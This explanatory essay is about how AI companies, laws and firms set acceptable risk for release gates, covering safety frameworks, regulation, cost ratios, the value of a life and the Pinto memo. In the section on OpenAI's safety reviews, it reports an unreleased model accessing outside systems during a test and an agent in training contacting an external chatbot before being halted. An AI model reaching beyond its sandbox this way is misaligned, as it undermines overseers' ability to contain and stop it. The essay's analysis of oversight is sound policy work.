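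The main argument for capability thresholds is that a developer can test what a model can do before releasing it, whereas nobody has good data on how often models cause catastrophes. But models with the same capability can pose very different levels of risk, depending on their safeguards. Suppose 20 groups a year try to use a model for a devastating attack, and 5% of those who get past its safeguards succeed. If the safeguards stop 99% of attempts, the chance of a successful attack is about 1% a year. If they stop 90%, it is about 10%. The risk a company accepts therefore depends on how effective it requires its safeguards to be. Stelling and colleagues found no framework with a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that may get through.

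Outcome thresholds specify the size of a harm but not what probability of it is acceptable. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's figures are much lower, but that doesn't make xAI more cautious. A company that accepts a one-in-a-million chance of 5,000 deaths accepts far less expected harm than one that accepts a 1% chance of 200.

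A risk threshold combines the two, but none of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study had published one. Such a threshold would cap risk, like the hypothetical bank's $10 million limit on expected losses, but would not show how harmful a company considers a needless delay.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a baseline. The baseline could be a world without AI, the tools already on the market, or the models competitors have released.

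Counting only added risk makes sense because C_FA, in Elkan's version of the cost matrix, is the extra cost of approving an unsafe submission instead of holding it. Suppose an unsafe model would do $100 million of harm and needlessly delaying a safe one would cost $1 million. Then R is 100 and the threshold is about 1%. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, people might use that one to do 90% of the same harm anyway. Holding the new model would then prevent only $10 million of harm, so R falls to 10 and the threshold rises to about 9%.

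This calculation takes the rival's release as given. If two companies are each about to release such a model, each can argue that the other will release anyway and that its own release adds only $10 million of harm. Yet if both held back, they would prevent the full $100 million of harm.

A baseline that includes competitors' models also rises over time. In the invented example below, the annual risk of a catastrophe is 1% before any of the models is released, and each company limits itself to adding at most half a percentage point.

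| Release | Annual risk afterwards | Added to the risk just before this release | Added to the original 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's first model | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Company B's model | 2.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Company C's model | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Company A's second model | 3.0% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |

If the baseline is whatever is already on the market, all four models pass and the risk triples. Only the first model passes if the baseline stays fixed at the original 1%.

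Several frameworks allow this kind of comparison. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike version 2.0, lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. OpenAI's framework also has a marginal-risk clause. In the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI assessed, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection. Anthropic added that it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

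Meta's wording has a similar effect. If two models on the market could each enable the same attack, neither "uniquely" enables it, so a competitor's release could take a Meta model below the threshold without any change to the model.

Stelling and colleagues report researchers' concern that such clauses could weaken standards across the industry. They also report the opposing view of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Both concerns are reasonable. A company that holds back alone may lose business and prevent little harm, so a fixed baseline is easier to defend if it binds every company.

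The baseline can also move without a clause about competitors. Under one of Anthropic's standards for safeguards, a model passes if people could not use it to become much more able to cause a catastrophe than they would be with other available tools. As those tools improve, a model of the same ability adds less and passes more easily.

### The SaferAI study

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, taken from an earlier SaferAI-led proposal that drew on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher initially scored most of the criteria and another scored those on governance, then two others reviewed all the scores. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice, 10% if it barely did, and 100% if it met the highest possible standard.

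The median overall score was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The table gives the overall scores and the scores for three matters that directly concern who sets the acceptable level of risk and who checks it.

| Company | Overall | Defining a risk tolerance | Consulting the public or regulators about it | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
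| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 0% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 0% | 50% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 0% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. It also states that it sets no acceptance criteria for risks from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend.

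The scores for consultation are even lower. This criterion measures whether a company holds public consultations or seeks guidance from regulators, where available, when it sets its risk tolerance. Google DeepMind received its 10% for referring to "relevant high-quality research" and information shared in industry forums, neither of which involves the public or a regulator. In effect, none of the twelve frameworks commits the company to asking anyone outside the industry how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic and G42 promise to give governments certain information, such as news of a model with dangerous capabilities, but not to ask them what level of risk to accept.

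Aircraft manufacturers and nuclear operators work to limits on how often a serious accident may occur. AI companies could have good reasons for departing from the risk levels that other industries use, but none of their frameworks gives any.

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft did best because its ordinary internal audits cover its framework, although it is unclear whether they examine AI risks or only compliance with procedure. External audits were more common. G42 promises one every year, and Anthropic promised a review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Reviewers could therefore confirm that the right executives had signed a risk report and never assess whether the risk was too high.

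Executives usually make the final decision. According to the frameworks that SaferAI assessed, OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", and Anthropic's chief executive decides together with its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its framework. OpenAI's board can reverse its leadership's decisions.

#### Limits of the scores

The study covers only what companies promise in their frameworks, so a company that scored zero for consultation may still have discussed acceptable risk with a regulator, and a company with a high score may not keep its promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite having committed to share evaluation results.

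The scores also measure only whether a commitment exists, so a company could state a precise risk tolerance that is far too lenient and still score well. Smaller companies may find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to act on them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the researchers regard as leading in capability.

SaferAI helped develop the proposal behind its criteria, so it is not a neutral judge of them. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Other assessors rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, for instance, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, partly because it considers more than the frameworks.

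These objections apply less to the findings on tolerance and consultation. Checking whether a framework contains a probability or a commitment to consult the public takes very little judgement, less than deciding whether it deserves 25% or 50%. Almost all the scores on these points are at or near zero, so a different weighting would hardly change the findings.

### Framework changes and assessments in 2026

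Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them. Google DeepMind had defined one capability threshold by an example, a doubling of the pace of AI progress compared with 2020–2024. The new version refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". xAI changed several promises about what it "would" do into statements about what it "may" do. Neither company clearly explained its changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether they reflect experience with limits that did not work.

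Anthropic published version 3 of its policy in February 2026, so the SaferAI scores describe an earlier version. The new version dropped the company's commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. Unlike the other two companies, Anthropic publicly explained its reasons for the change at length.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) suggests that the main gaps remain. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to early June. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. The other five companies got a D or worse. The index found that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. It recommended that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk,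 and that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override internal safety advisers. It also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without senior executives' agreement.

The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or cancelled promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stop at the same time on verifiable terms. Under such a condition, a company whose model is too risky does not have to hold it back unless the others also stop.

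The Institute campaigns on AI risk, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Its grades therefore partly reflect whether a company agrees with the Institute. Its findings on thresholds are more reliable, because they match SaferAI's and anyone can check them against the frameworks.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit Californian and European law. In its announcement (2026), OpenAI describes its older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. By August, the company was rewriting its safety rules and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and feedback, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach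 ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

### OpenAI's safety reviews and safety cases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a revised process in which a model moves from research in an isolated environment to use by employees on real work, and then to public release. Before each move, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model, according to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

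A model can cause harm in different ways at each of the three stages. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. Once employees use the model, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, so a mistake can do more damage. Public release adds users who may try to misuse it. Approval at one stage is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe enough for the next.

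A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In September, a configuration fault let an AI agent in training send a question to an external chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job.

The 35-second figure resembles an impact tolerance in banking, since it limits how long a problem may continue after someone orders a halt. It does not limit the probability of a problem, so a training run with a 1% chance of a serious escape and one with a 10% chance could both meet it. The other figures in 日本時事新聞's summary do not show what probability of harm OpenAI would accept either.

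A safety case could fill that gap. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still writing a framework for them.

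A safety case can't be precise unless its conclusion is. Suppose OpenAI presents evidence that a training run has at most a 0.5% chance of a serious escape. The case succeeds if OpenAI's limit is 1% and fails if it is 0.1%. If OpenAI has no stated limit, reviewers have to decide whether 0.5% is acceptable after seeing the result, when stopping the run would already be expensive. OpenAI's published guidelines describe what evidence to collect and how to investigate incidents, but do not appear to give such a limit.

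### What AI law requires

Lawmakers could set the acceptable level of risk themselves, but current law mostly either makes companies set one or only makes them disclose what they have chosen.

| Rule | Does it set a number? | What must the company do? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| EU Code of Practice, most powerful general-purpose models | No | Set measurable criteria for acceptable risk, justify them and stop if a model fails them |
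| California's SB 53 | Only for how large a catastrophe is | Publish its thresholds and follow its own framework |
| US NIST framework | No | Nothing, because the framework is voluntary |
| US federal bills, late 2026 | Apparently not | Accept that a regulator could block a dangerous model |

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Its rules for high-risk systems, which take effect in stages, cover uses such as hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness, so they would apply to the hypothetical bank's loan model. Article 9 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The risk that remains after all safeguards, both from each hazard and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable".

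The article does not specify a level or say who makes the judgement. In practice the provider makes it first, as the party that runs the risk management process and in many cases also certifies that its own system complies. The Act does require testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance, so the bank would have to commit to some figures, such as a maximum error rate for its loan model, but it would choose them itself. It could use a cost ratio of 10 or of 16 and call the remaining risk acceptable either way. A national authority can later order changes if it finds that a system presents a risk.

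The Act requires providers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in its final form in July 2025. Its safety chapter has the most demanding requirements on acceptable risk of all the rules discussed here. For each systemic risk, signatories must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that their model has not yet reached. Probability estimates are optional. Signatories must also explain why their tiers keep the risk acceptable, leave a safety margin for errors in their tests, and proceed with a model only if they determine that the risks are acceptable.

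The Code therefore calls for much of what SaferAI found missing. No company scored above 50% for showing that its thresholds would keep risk within its own tolerance, and half scored 10% or less. But a company could define a "measurable" tier without stating a probability of harm. For example, it could use a score on a test of hacking skill, which would give little indication of how often people would use the model to do damage.

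Here too, the company first decides whether the risk is acceptable, but its decision may not be final. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a provider restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and to fine it. If the Commission did this to a model whose developer had judged the risk acceptable, it would in effect be setting a stricter limit. Other companies could then learn roughly where the limit lies, although a single case would not establish a general numerical limit.

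#### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and how they reduce the risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition specifies the size of the harm, but the law does not set how likely such an incident may be before a company has to hold a model back.

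The legal definition can still matter because companies may set a much higher threshold themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it affects thousands of people, while its Frontier Governance Framework covers catastrophic risks as California defines them. An incident that killed 200 people could therefore fall under the Frontier Governance Framework but be too small to count as severe under the Preparedness Framework.

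The law also requires a company to follow its own framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to be vague, and the law does not require them to state their chosen level of risk precisely. If a framework limits successful attacks on a model's safeguards to 1% of attempts and the rate in tests is 2%, the company has plainly broken its commitment. A violation is much harder to prove if the framework requires the company to reduce such attacks "as appropriate".

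#### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as advice for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because NIST considers that the right level depends on the use and can change over time. Where no law or industry norm exists, NIST advises organisations to define their own reasonable tolerance. It also advises them to stop development or deployment if a system presents unacceptable risks, for example if severe harm is already happening, but it leaves them to decide when a less obvious risk has become unacceptable.

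NIST's position makes sense for a document that covers everything from spam filters to medical devices, since a single risk tolerance would be wrong for nearly all of them. The argument is weaker for frontier models, because only a few companies build them and the harms that most concern those companies, such as help with biological weapons, are much the same for each.

#### Federal bills that could block a release

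Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The proposals differ in how much of the decision about acceptable risk they would take away from companies. The MONITOR Act would require a regulator to approve each advanced model before its release. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

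None of the three appears to define "dangerous" by a probability of harm. A regulator with the power to block releases would still need a threshold, and it could leave that threshold as vague as companies do now. But it would have to apply the threshold to more than one company, and outsiders could estimate the threshold from a series of decisions, as an auditor can for any other gate.

### The White House Accord

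The federal government currently relies on voluntary audits. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and says the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

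The companies met the administration's AI task force in December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Reuters gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for minimum standards on internal controls.

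The Accord addresses a weakness in internal audit. In the SaferAI study, none of the companies that signed it scored above 25% in that area, counting xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. But the commitments reported so far concern who will check the companies' controls, and none states an acceptable level of risk. An auditor can confirm that OpenAI held a safety review before releasing a model, but to confirm that the remaining risk was acceptable, the auditor would need a limit from OpenAI or the government, or would have to choose one.

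It is also unclear how independent and thorough the audits will be. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and said they fulfilled its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and finds OpenAI's claim plausible, but argues that the arrangement falls short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the Accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do this work.

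The standards due in January could still require each company to state a risk limit for its auditors to check. If the standards cover only procedures, a company could pass every audit under the Accord while accepting ten times as much risk as a competitor.

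## Whose losses are counted

Two companies can state the same cost ratio of 50 but count different losses. One may use a private count, which includes only the firm's own losses, such as fines, refunds and lost sales. The other may use a social count, which also includes losses to customers, third parties and anyone else the product affects. For the same gate, the two counts can give thresholds more than ten times apart, and the private count does not always give the more lenient one.

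### Two gates that err in opposite directions

Suppose a software company sells an AI agent that writes and sends emails for its customers. An unsafe update would help fraudsters impersonate people, and most of the victims would never have dealt with the company. A second company sells software that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An unsafe version would miss cases, and courts would make the company pay for most of the harm. The figures below are invented and in thousands of dollars.

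| | Email agent | Sepsis software |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss from a false approval | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Part of that loss that reaches the firm | 50 | 800 |
| Firm's loss from a false hold | 10 | 10 |
| Other people's loss from a false hold | 5 | 190 |
| Private cost ratio | 50 / 10 = 5 | 800 / 10 = 80 |
| Private threshold | 16.7% | 1.2% |
| Social cost ratio | 1,000 / 15 = 67 | 1,000 / 200 = 5 |
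| Social threshold | 1.5% | 16.7% |

If an update to the email company's product has a 5% chance of being unsafe, the company's own expected loss is 2.5 from approving and 9.5 from holding, so its gate approves the update. The expected loss to everyone is 50 from approving and about 14 from holding, so the gate approves too much.

The sepsis company makes the opposite mistake. Its own loss would be 40 if it approved the update and 9.5 if it held it, so it holds it. The combined loss to everyone is 50 from approving and 190 from holding, because patients go without better warnings while they wait. Few of those patients will know that a better version existed, so the company hears little about the harm its delay does.

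The gap between the private and social ratios depends on how much the firm's shares of the two losses differ. The private ratio equals the social ratio multiplied by the firm's share of the false-approval loss and divided by its share of the false-hold loss. The email company bears 5% of the false-approval loss and 67% of the false-hold loss, so its private ratio is far too low. The sepsis company bears 80% of the first and 5% of the second, so its ratio is 16 times too high. If the two shares were equal, the private threshold would be correct, even for a firm that bore only 1% of each loss. Liability and insurance can change these shares.

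Even if a firm bore the same share of both losses, it would use reviewers too little, because it pays the whole cost of each review. Suppose the email company bore a tenth of each loss, 100 for a wrong approval and 1.5 for a wrong hold, and a review cost 5. The company would choose between approving and holding at the right threshold, a 1.5% risk. If everyone's losses were counted, it should review any update with a risk between 0.5% and 67%. But it would never order a review, because holding an update would cost it at most 1.5.

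A social count also has to exclude transfers between parties. When the sepsis company compensates a patient, part of the patient's loss moves to the company, so adding the payment to the harm would count that part twice. Similarly, some private losses are not social losses. If the email company loses 10 through a delay, but 8 of that is profit that goes to a rival, the social loss from a false hold falls from 15 to 7, and the social threshold falls from 1.5% to 0.7%.

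### Constants that leave out the people harmed

The German credit matrix, even once corrected, is a private count. Recent papers on AI show several other ways to leave people out.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes building legal and company rules into the software that runs AI agents, so that it checks their actions as they happen. A worked example assigns a loss of 1 unit of throughput to blocking a valid action, 5 units of operator time to sending an action to a human, and 100 units of "regulatory and reputational exposure" to missing a violation. All three are losses to the firm. The harm a violation does to people counts only if it leads to a fine or bad publicity, so a harmful violation that nobody notices adds nothing to the total.

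The constants also leave out the harm to people affected by a wrong block. They set the loss at 5 for a review and only 1 for a block, so a gate that minimised loss would never send an action to a human. If the blocked action is a benefit payment worth 40 units to the person waiting for it, the loss from a wrong block rises to 41. The gate should then send the action to a human whenever the chance of a violation is between 5% and 88%.

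The framework describes choosing error rates as a decision about allocating the firm's capital, but its intended uses include hiring, student assessment and border control, where errors would mostly hurt people outside the firm. Besanson says the figures are only illustrative, and the framework also has limits that no gain can override.

*From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (Bench, 2026) counts medical spending as a loss, but not illness itself. The paper concerns a program that looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, in data from a wearable sensor. A false alarm costs $690.15 for a further test and a doctor's assessment. A missed case costs the yearly probability of a stroke multiplied by $44,929, the price of treating one. The last column below adds an invented $500,000 per stroke for the patient's own loss, averaged over deaths, disabilities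 and recoveries.

| Yearly stroke risk if missed | Cost of a missed case | Report a case above | Report a case above, with the patient's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $1,123 | 38.1% | 4.8% |
| 3.7% | $1,662 | 29.3% | 3.3% |
| 5.5% | $2,471 | 21.8% | 2.3% |

Under the published costs, a patient in the lowest-risk group with a 30% chance of having the condition would get no follow-up. With the added $500,000, the program should report anyone whose chance is above about 5%.

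Bench also sets the cost of a correct detection at zero, to isolate the cost of errors. The paper's figures for tests, visits, blood-thinning drugs and treatment of bleeding come to about $4,116 a year for each case found, which is more than the cost of a missed case in every row. On medical spending alone, the cheapest policy would therefore be to report nobody, as with the clinic that counted only its direct costs of lead poisoning. The reason to screen is to prevent deaths and disabilities, which the model does not price. Bench calls it a toy model, says that lower costs do not necessarily mean better outcomes for patients, and warns that a cost estimate presented without its assumptions can look more objective than it is.

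Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, do count outsiders, by keeping separate cost matrices for a lender and its applicants. In their main simulation, a default costs the lender 5 and a repaid loan earns it 1. Each refusal costs an applicant 1. The lender then chooses the rule that minimises

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

where λ, the fairness weight, runs from 0 to 1. One version measures unfairness by the refusal rate of the group that lenders refuse more often. The other uses the gap between the two groups' refusal rates.

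Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants using US credit-score data for Black and white consumers. They assumed that an applicant's score rises after a repayment, falls by 150 points after a default and falls by 50 after a refusal, and that the lender later faces the same people with their new scores. When a repayment added 75 points and unfairness was measured by the worse-off group's refusal rate, for every fairness weight below about 0.19 there was a higher weight that was at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. At 0.19, Black applicants needed a score of about 580 instead of 655, and the score white applicants needed was unchanged. A lender that ignored applicants' losses would have turned away people who could have become better customers.

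The result depends on how the model measures each side's losses. It measures unfairness by the gap, so the lender could reduce unfairness by refusing more white applicants. When the lender gave fairness a weight near 0.4, it raised their required score from about 600 to 700. A count of losses to society would include those extra refusals. The lender's later loss was lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

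In another test, applicants' scores fell after a default and could never rise. Valdrighi and colleagues measured the lender's loss by accuracy, which counts it as an error to refuse someone who would have repaid. This loss fell as the lender approved more Black applicants who then defaulted, because the lender could then correctly refuse people whose scores its own loans had helped to lower. A loss based only on the loans made showed no such improvement. The applicants' matrix counts only refusals, so it misses a borrower's unmanageable debt unless that debt leads to a later refusal.

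### The value of a statistical life

A social count that includes deaths has to measure them in the same unit as lost sales or delayed features. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will give up for a small reduction in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) explains it with wages. If workers receive an extra $910 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, then 10,000 of them together receive $9.1 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation adopted that figure in 2013 and has raised it since.

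The $9.1 million figure describes how people treat small risks, so it does not mean that anyone would accept that sum to die. It is roughly ten times a worker's lost earnings, which make up much of what courts award when someone dies. Compensation replaces income for the survivors, so a firm that prices a death at the usual award leaves out most of what the victim lost.

General Motors' faulty ignition switches show how the choice of which losses to count can change a decision. By 2014 the company had linked 13 deaths to the defect. At $9.1 million each, preventing them was worth $118 million, more than the estimated $100 million cost of a recall. The fine for failing to report the defect was $35 million, the legal maximum, so a company that counted only the fine would have decided against the recall. By January 2015 the administrator of the compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims,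 which raises the value of preventing the deaths to $455 million. Viscusi's calculation uses deaths known only afterwards, so it does not show what the company could have estimated at the time.

The calculation for a gate is simple once somebody has estimated the deaths, though most of the uncertainty is usually in that estimate. If an unsafe version of the sepsis software would cause 0.1 expected deaths before its withdrawal, those deaths add $910,000 to C_FA.

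The method fits customers better than third parties. The workers in the wage data accept a risk to themselves and get paid for it. Viscusi would hold a product to the level of safety that buyers would choose if they fully understood its risks, and those buyers also get the product and pay its price. A stranger whom a fraudster impersonates with the email agent has not agreed to the risk and gets nothing in return. Viscusi suggests treating the value of a statistical life as a minimum when setting penalties for defects, because people may object more to a product that raises their risk than they welcome an equal reduction in risk.

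Some regulators have become less willing to use such values. In January 2026, news organisations reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency would stop assigning monetary values to the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, two common air pollutants. The agency argued that earlier estimates had implied more certainty than the science supports and said it would still consider the health effects.

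These estimates are uncertain, but giving a range handles that better than omitting the value. Suppose a rule costs industry $100 million and would prevent between 5 and 50 deaths. At $9.1 million each, the benefit is between $46 million and $455 million, so the rule is probably worth having. If the agency leaves out the money value, it compares $100 million with a description of the benefit. Officials can still give the deaths great weight, but nobody outside can tell how much they gave. The problem is worse when a gate's owner leaves a harm out of C_FA because it is hard to value, since the gate then gives that harm no weight.

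### The Ford Pinto memo

The best-known attempt to price deaths in a product decision is a Ford memo from the 1970s. In 1972 a Ford Pinto, an inexpensive small car, stalled on a freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered disfiguring burns over his whole body. According to the California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The courts later cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

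By then the case was notorious. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) had reported that Ford waited eight years to make cheap improvements because they were unprofitable according to an internal analysis that put a dollar value on human life. The magazine also printed the calculation in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977).

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
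| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |

Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, showed in 1991 that Ford's memo does not contain the calculation in the popular story, that paying the families of dead Pinto drivers would be cheaper than fixing the car. According to the summary of his findings in Overlawyered's *Posts Tagged ‘Ford’*, the memo was about American cars in general, dealt with rollovers instead of rear-end collisions, and left out what Ford might have to pay in lawsuits. WardsAuto adds that Ford wrote it for federal regulators, who were considering a new safety rule and put a value on life themselves. The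 printed table supports parts of this correction, since its heading refers to a rollover test and it covers 12.5 million vehicles, while the magazine put the number of Pintos on the road at just over two million.

The memo's actual table is a crude social count, because it gives every expected death the same value, whoever would bear the loss. A comparison of lawsuits with repairs would be a private count, which would include the victims' deaths only as far as Ford had to pay for them. The main accusation against the memo is therefore wrong.

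Viscusi's criticism that $200,000 per death is far too low still holds. He says the figure came from court awards, although WardsAuto traces the practice of valuing lives to the regulators. With the other figures unchanged, the benefits would have equalled the costs at about $690,000 per death. Adjusted for inflation alone, the 2013 value of $9.1 million was worth about $1.6 million in the early 1970s. At that value, preventing the deaths alone would have been worth nearly $300 million, more than twice the cost of the change. People were poorer in the 1970s and might have paid less for safety, but the $1.6 million would have to fall by more than half before the costs exceeded the benefits.

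The correction does not show that the Pinto was safe, either. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reports Schwartz's figure of 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire a year for every million Pintos in use, close to the 7.3 for small cars generally. But the Pinto's death rate in rear-end fires was about 22% higher than that of comparable cars, although Schwartz warned against reading too much into this comparison. In 1978 regulators moved towards a recall, and Ford agreed to fit a shield and a longer filler pipe to protect the fuel tank.

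Many people condemned the memo for pricing lives at all. Viscusi describes similar trouble at Chrysler and General Motors, and says that juries punished companies for making such studies as well as for their faults. Hindsight is part of the explanation. Frank Easterbrook, a US appeals judge, wrote that an injured passenger appears in court "as a person, not a probability". After an accident, jurors compare $11 per car with one burned child, whereas the company had compared a total of $137.5 million with deaths among unknown people.

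The law was inconsistent. Two weeks before the Grimshaw case went to the jury, California's highest court had endorsed a standard that encouraged manufacturers to weigh a design's risks against its benefits, according to *Polishing up the Pinto*. Viscusi reports experiments with mock jurors suggesting that even a sound analysis would not protect a company from punitive damages.

A company can respond by writing nothing down. General Motors told its staff to avoid words such as "safety", "defect" and "dangerous" in reports, and a 315-page investigation of its ignition switches mentioned no study of their safety. Viscusi suspects that fear of lawsuits helped to create this culture but concedes that nobody has established the link. The same fear could help explain why approval gates rarely have written loss constants. But a company without a written price still trades safety against cost whenever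 it approves a product. The jurors' reaction also suggests that people may object to adding up gains and deaths at all, and a better price would not remove that objection.

### Objections to a single sum

In a social count, the best decision is the one with the smallest total loss across everyone, which makes it easy to miss who gains and who loses. Suppose an update to the email agent has a 1% risk, below the social threshold of 1.5%. Approving it has an expected loss of 10, of which 9.5 falls on strangers. Holding it has an expected loss of about 15, all of it on the company and its customers. Approval has the smaller total, even though strangers bear nearly all the risk and get none of the benefit.

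In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts instead from the person exposed. He holds that everyone has a right, though not an absolute one, not to be put at risk by others. Enforcing this right strictly would make ordinary life impossible, since anyone who drives a car endangers other people. Hansson therefore accepts an exposure if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can pass this test, because most people who face traffic danger also benefit from roads. The email update fails it unless the strangers gain from such agents in some other way.

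Defenders of the sum can reply that people who lose from one decision gain from others, so nearly everyone comes out ahead in the long run. A firm could check this by keeping running totals for each group its approvals affect. The claim is weakest where the same people lose repeatedly, as when an app collects the details of people without accounts from its users' phones. Defenders can also reply that the winners could compensate the losers. In the example, the company and its customers could pay the strangers the full 9.5 and still be about 5 better off. But this would help the strangers only if they were actually paid.

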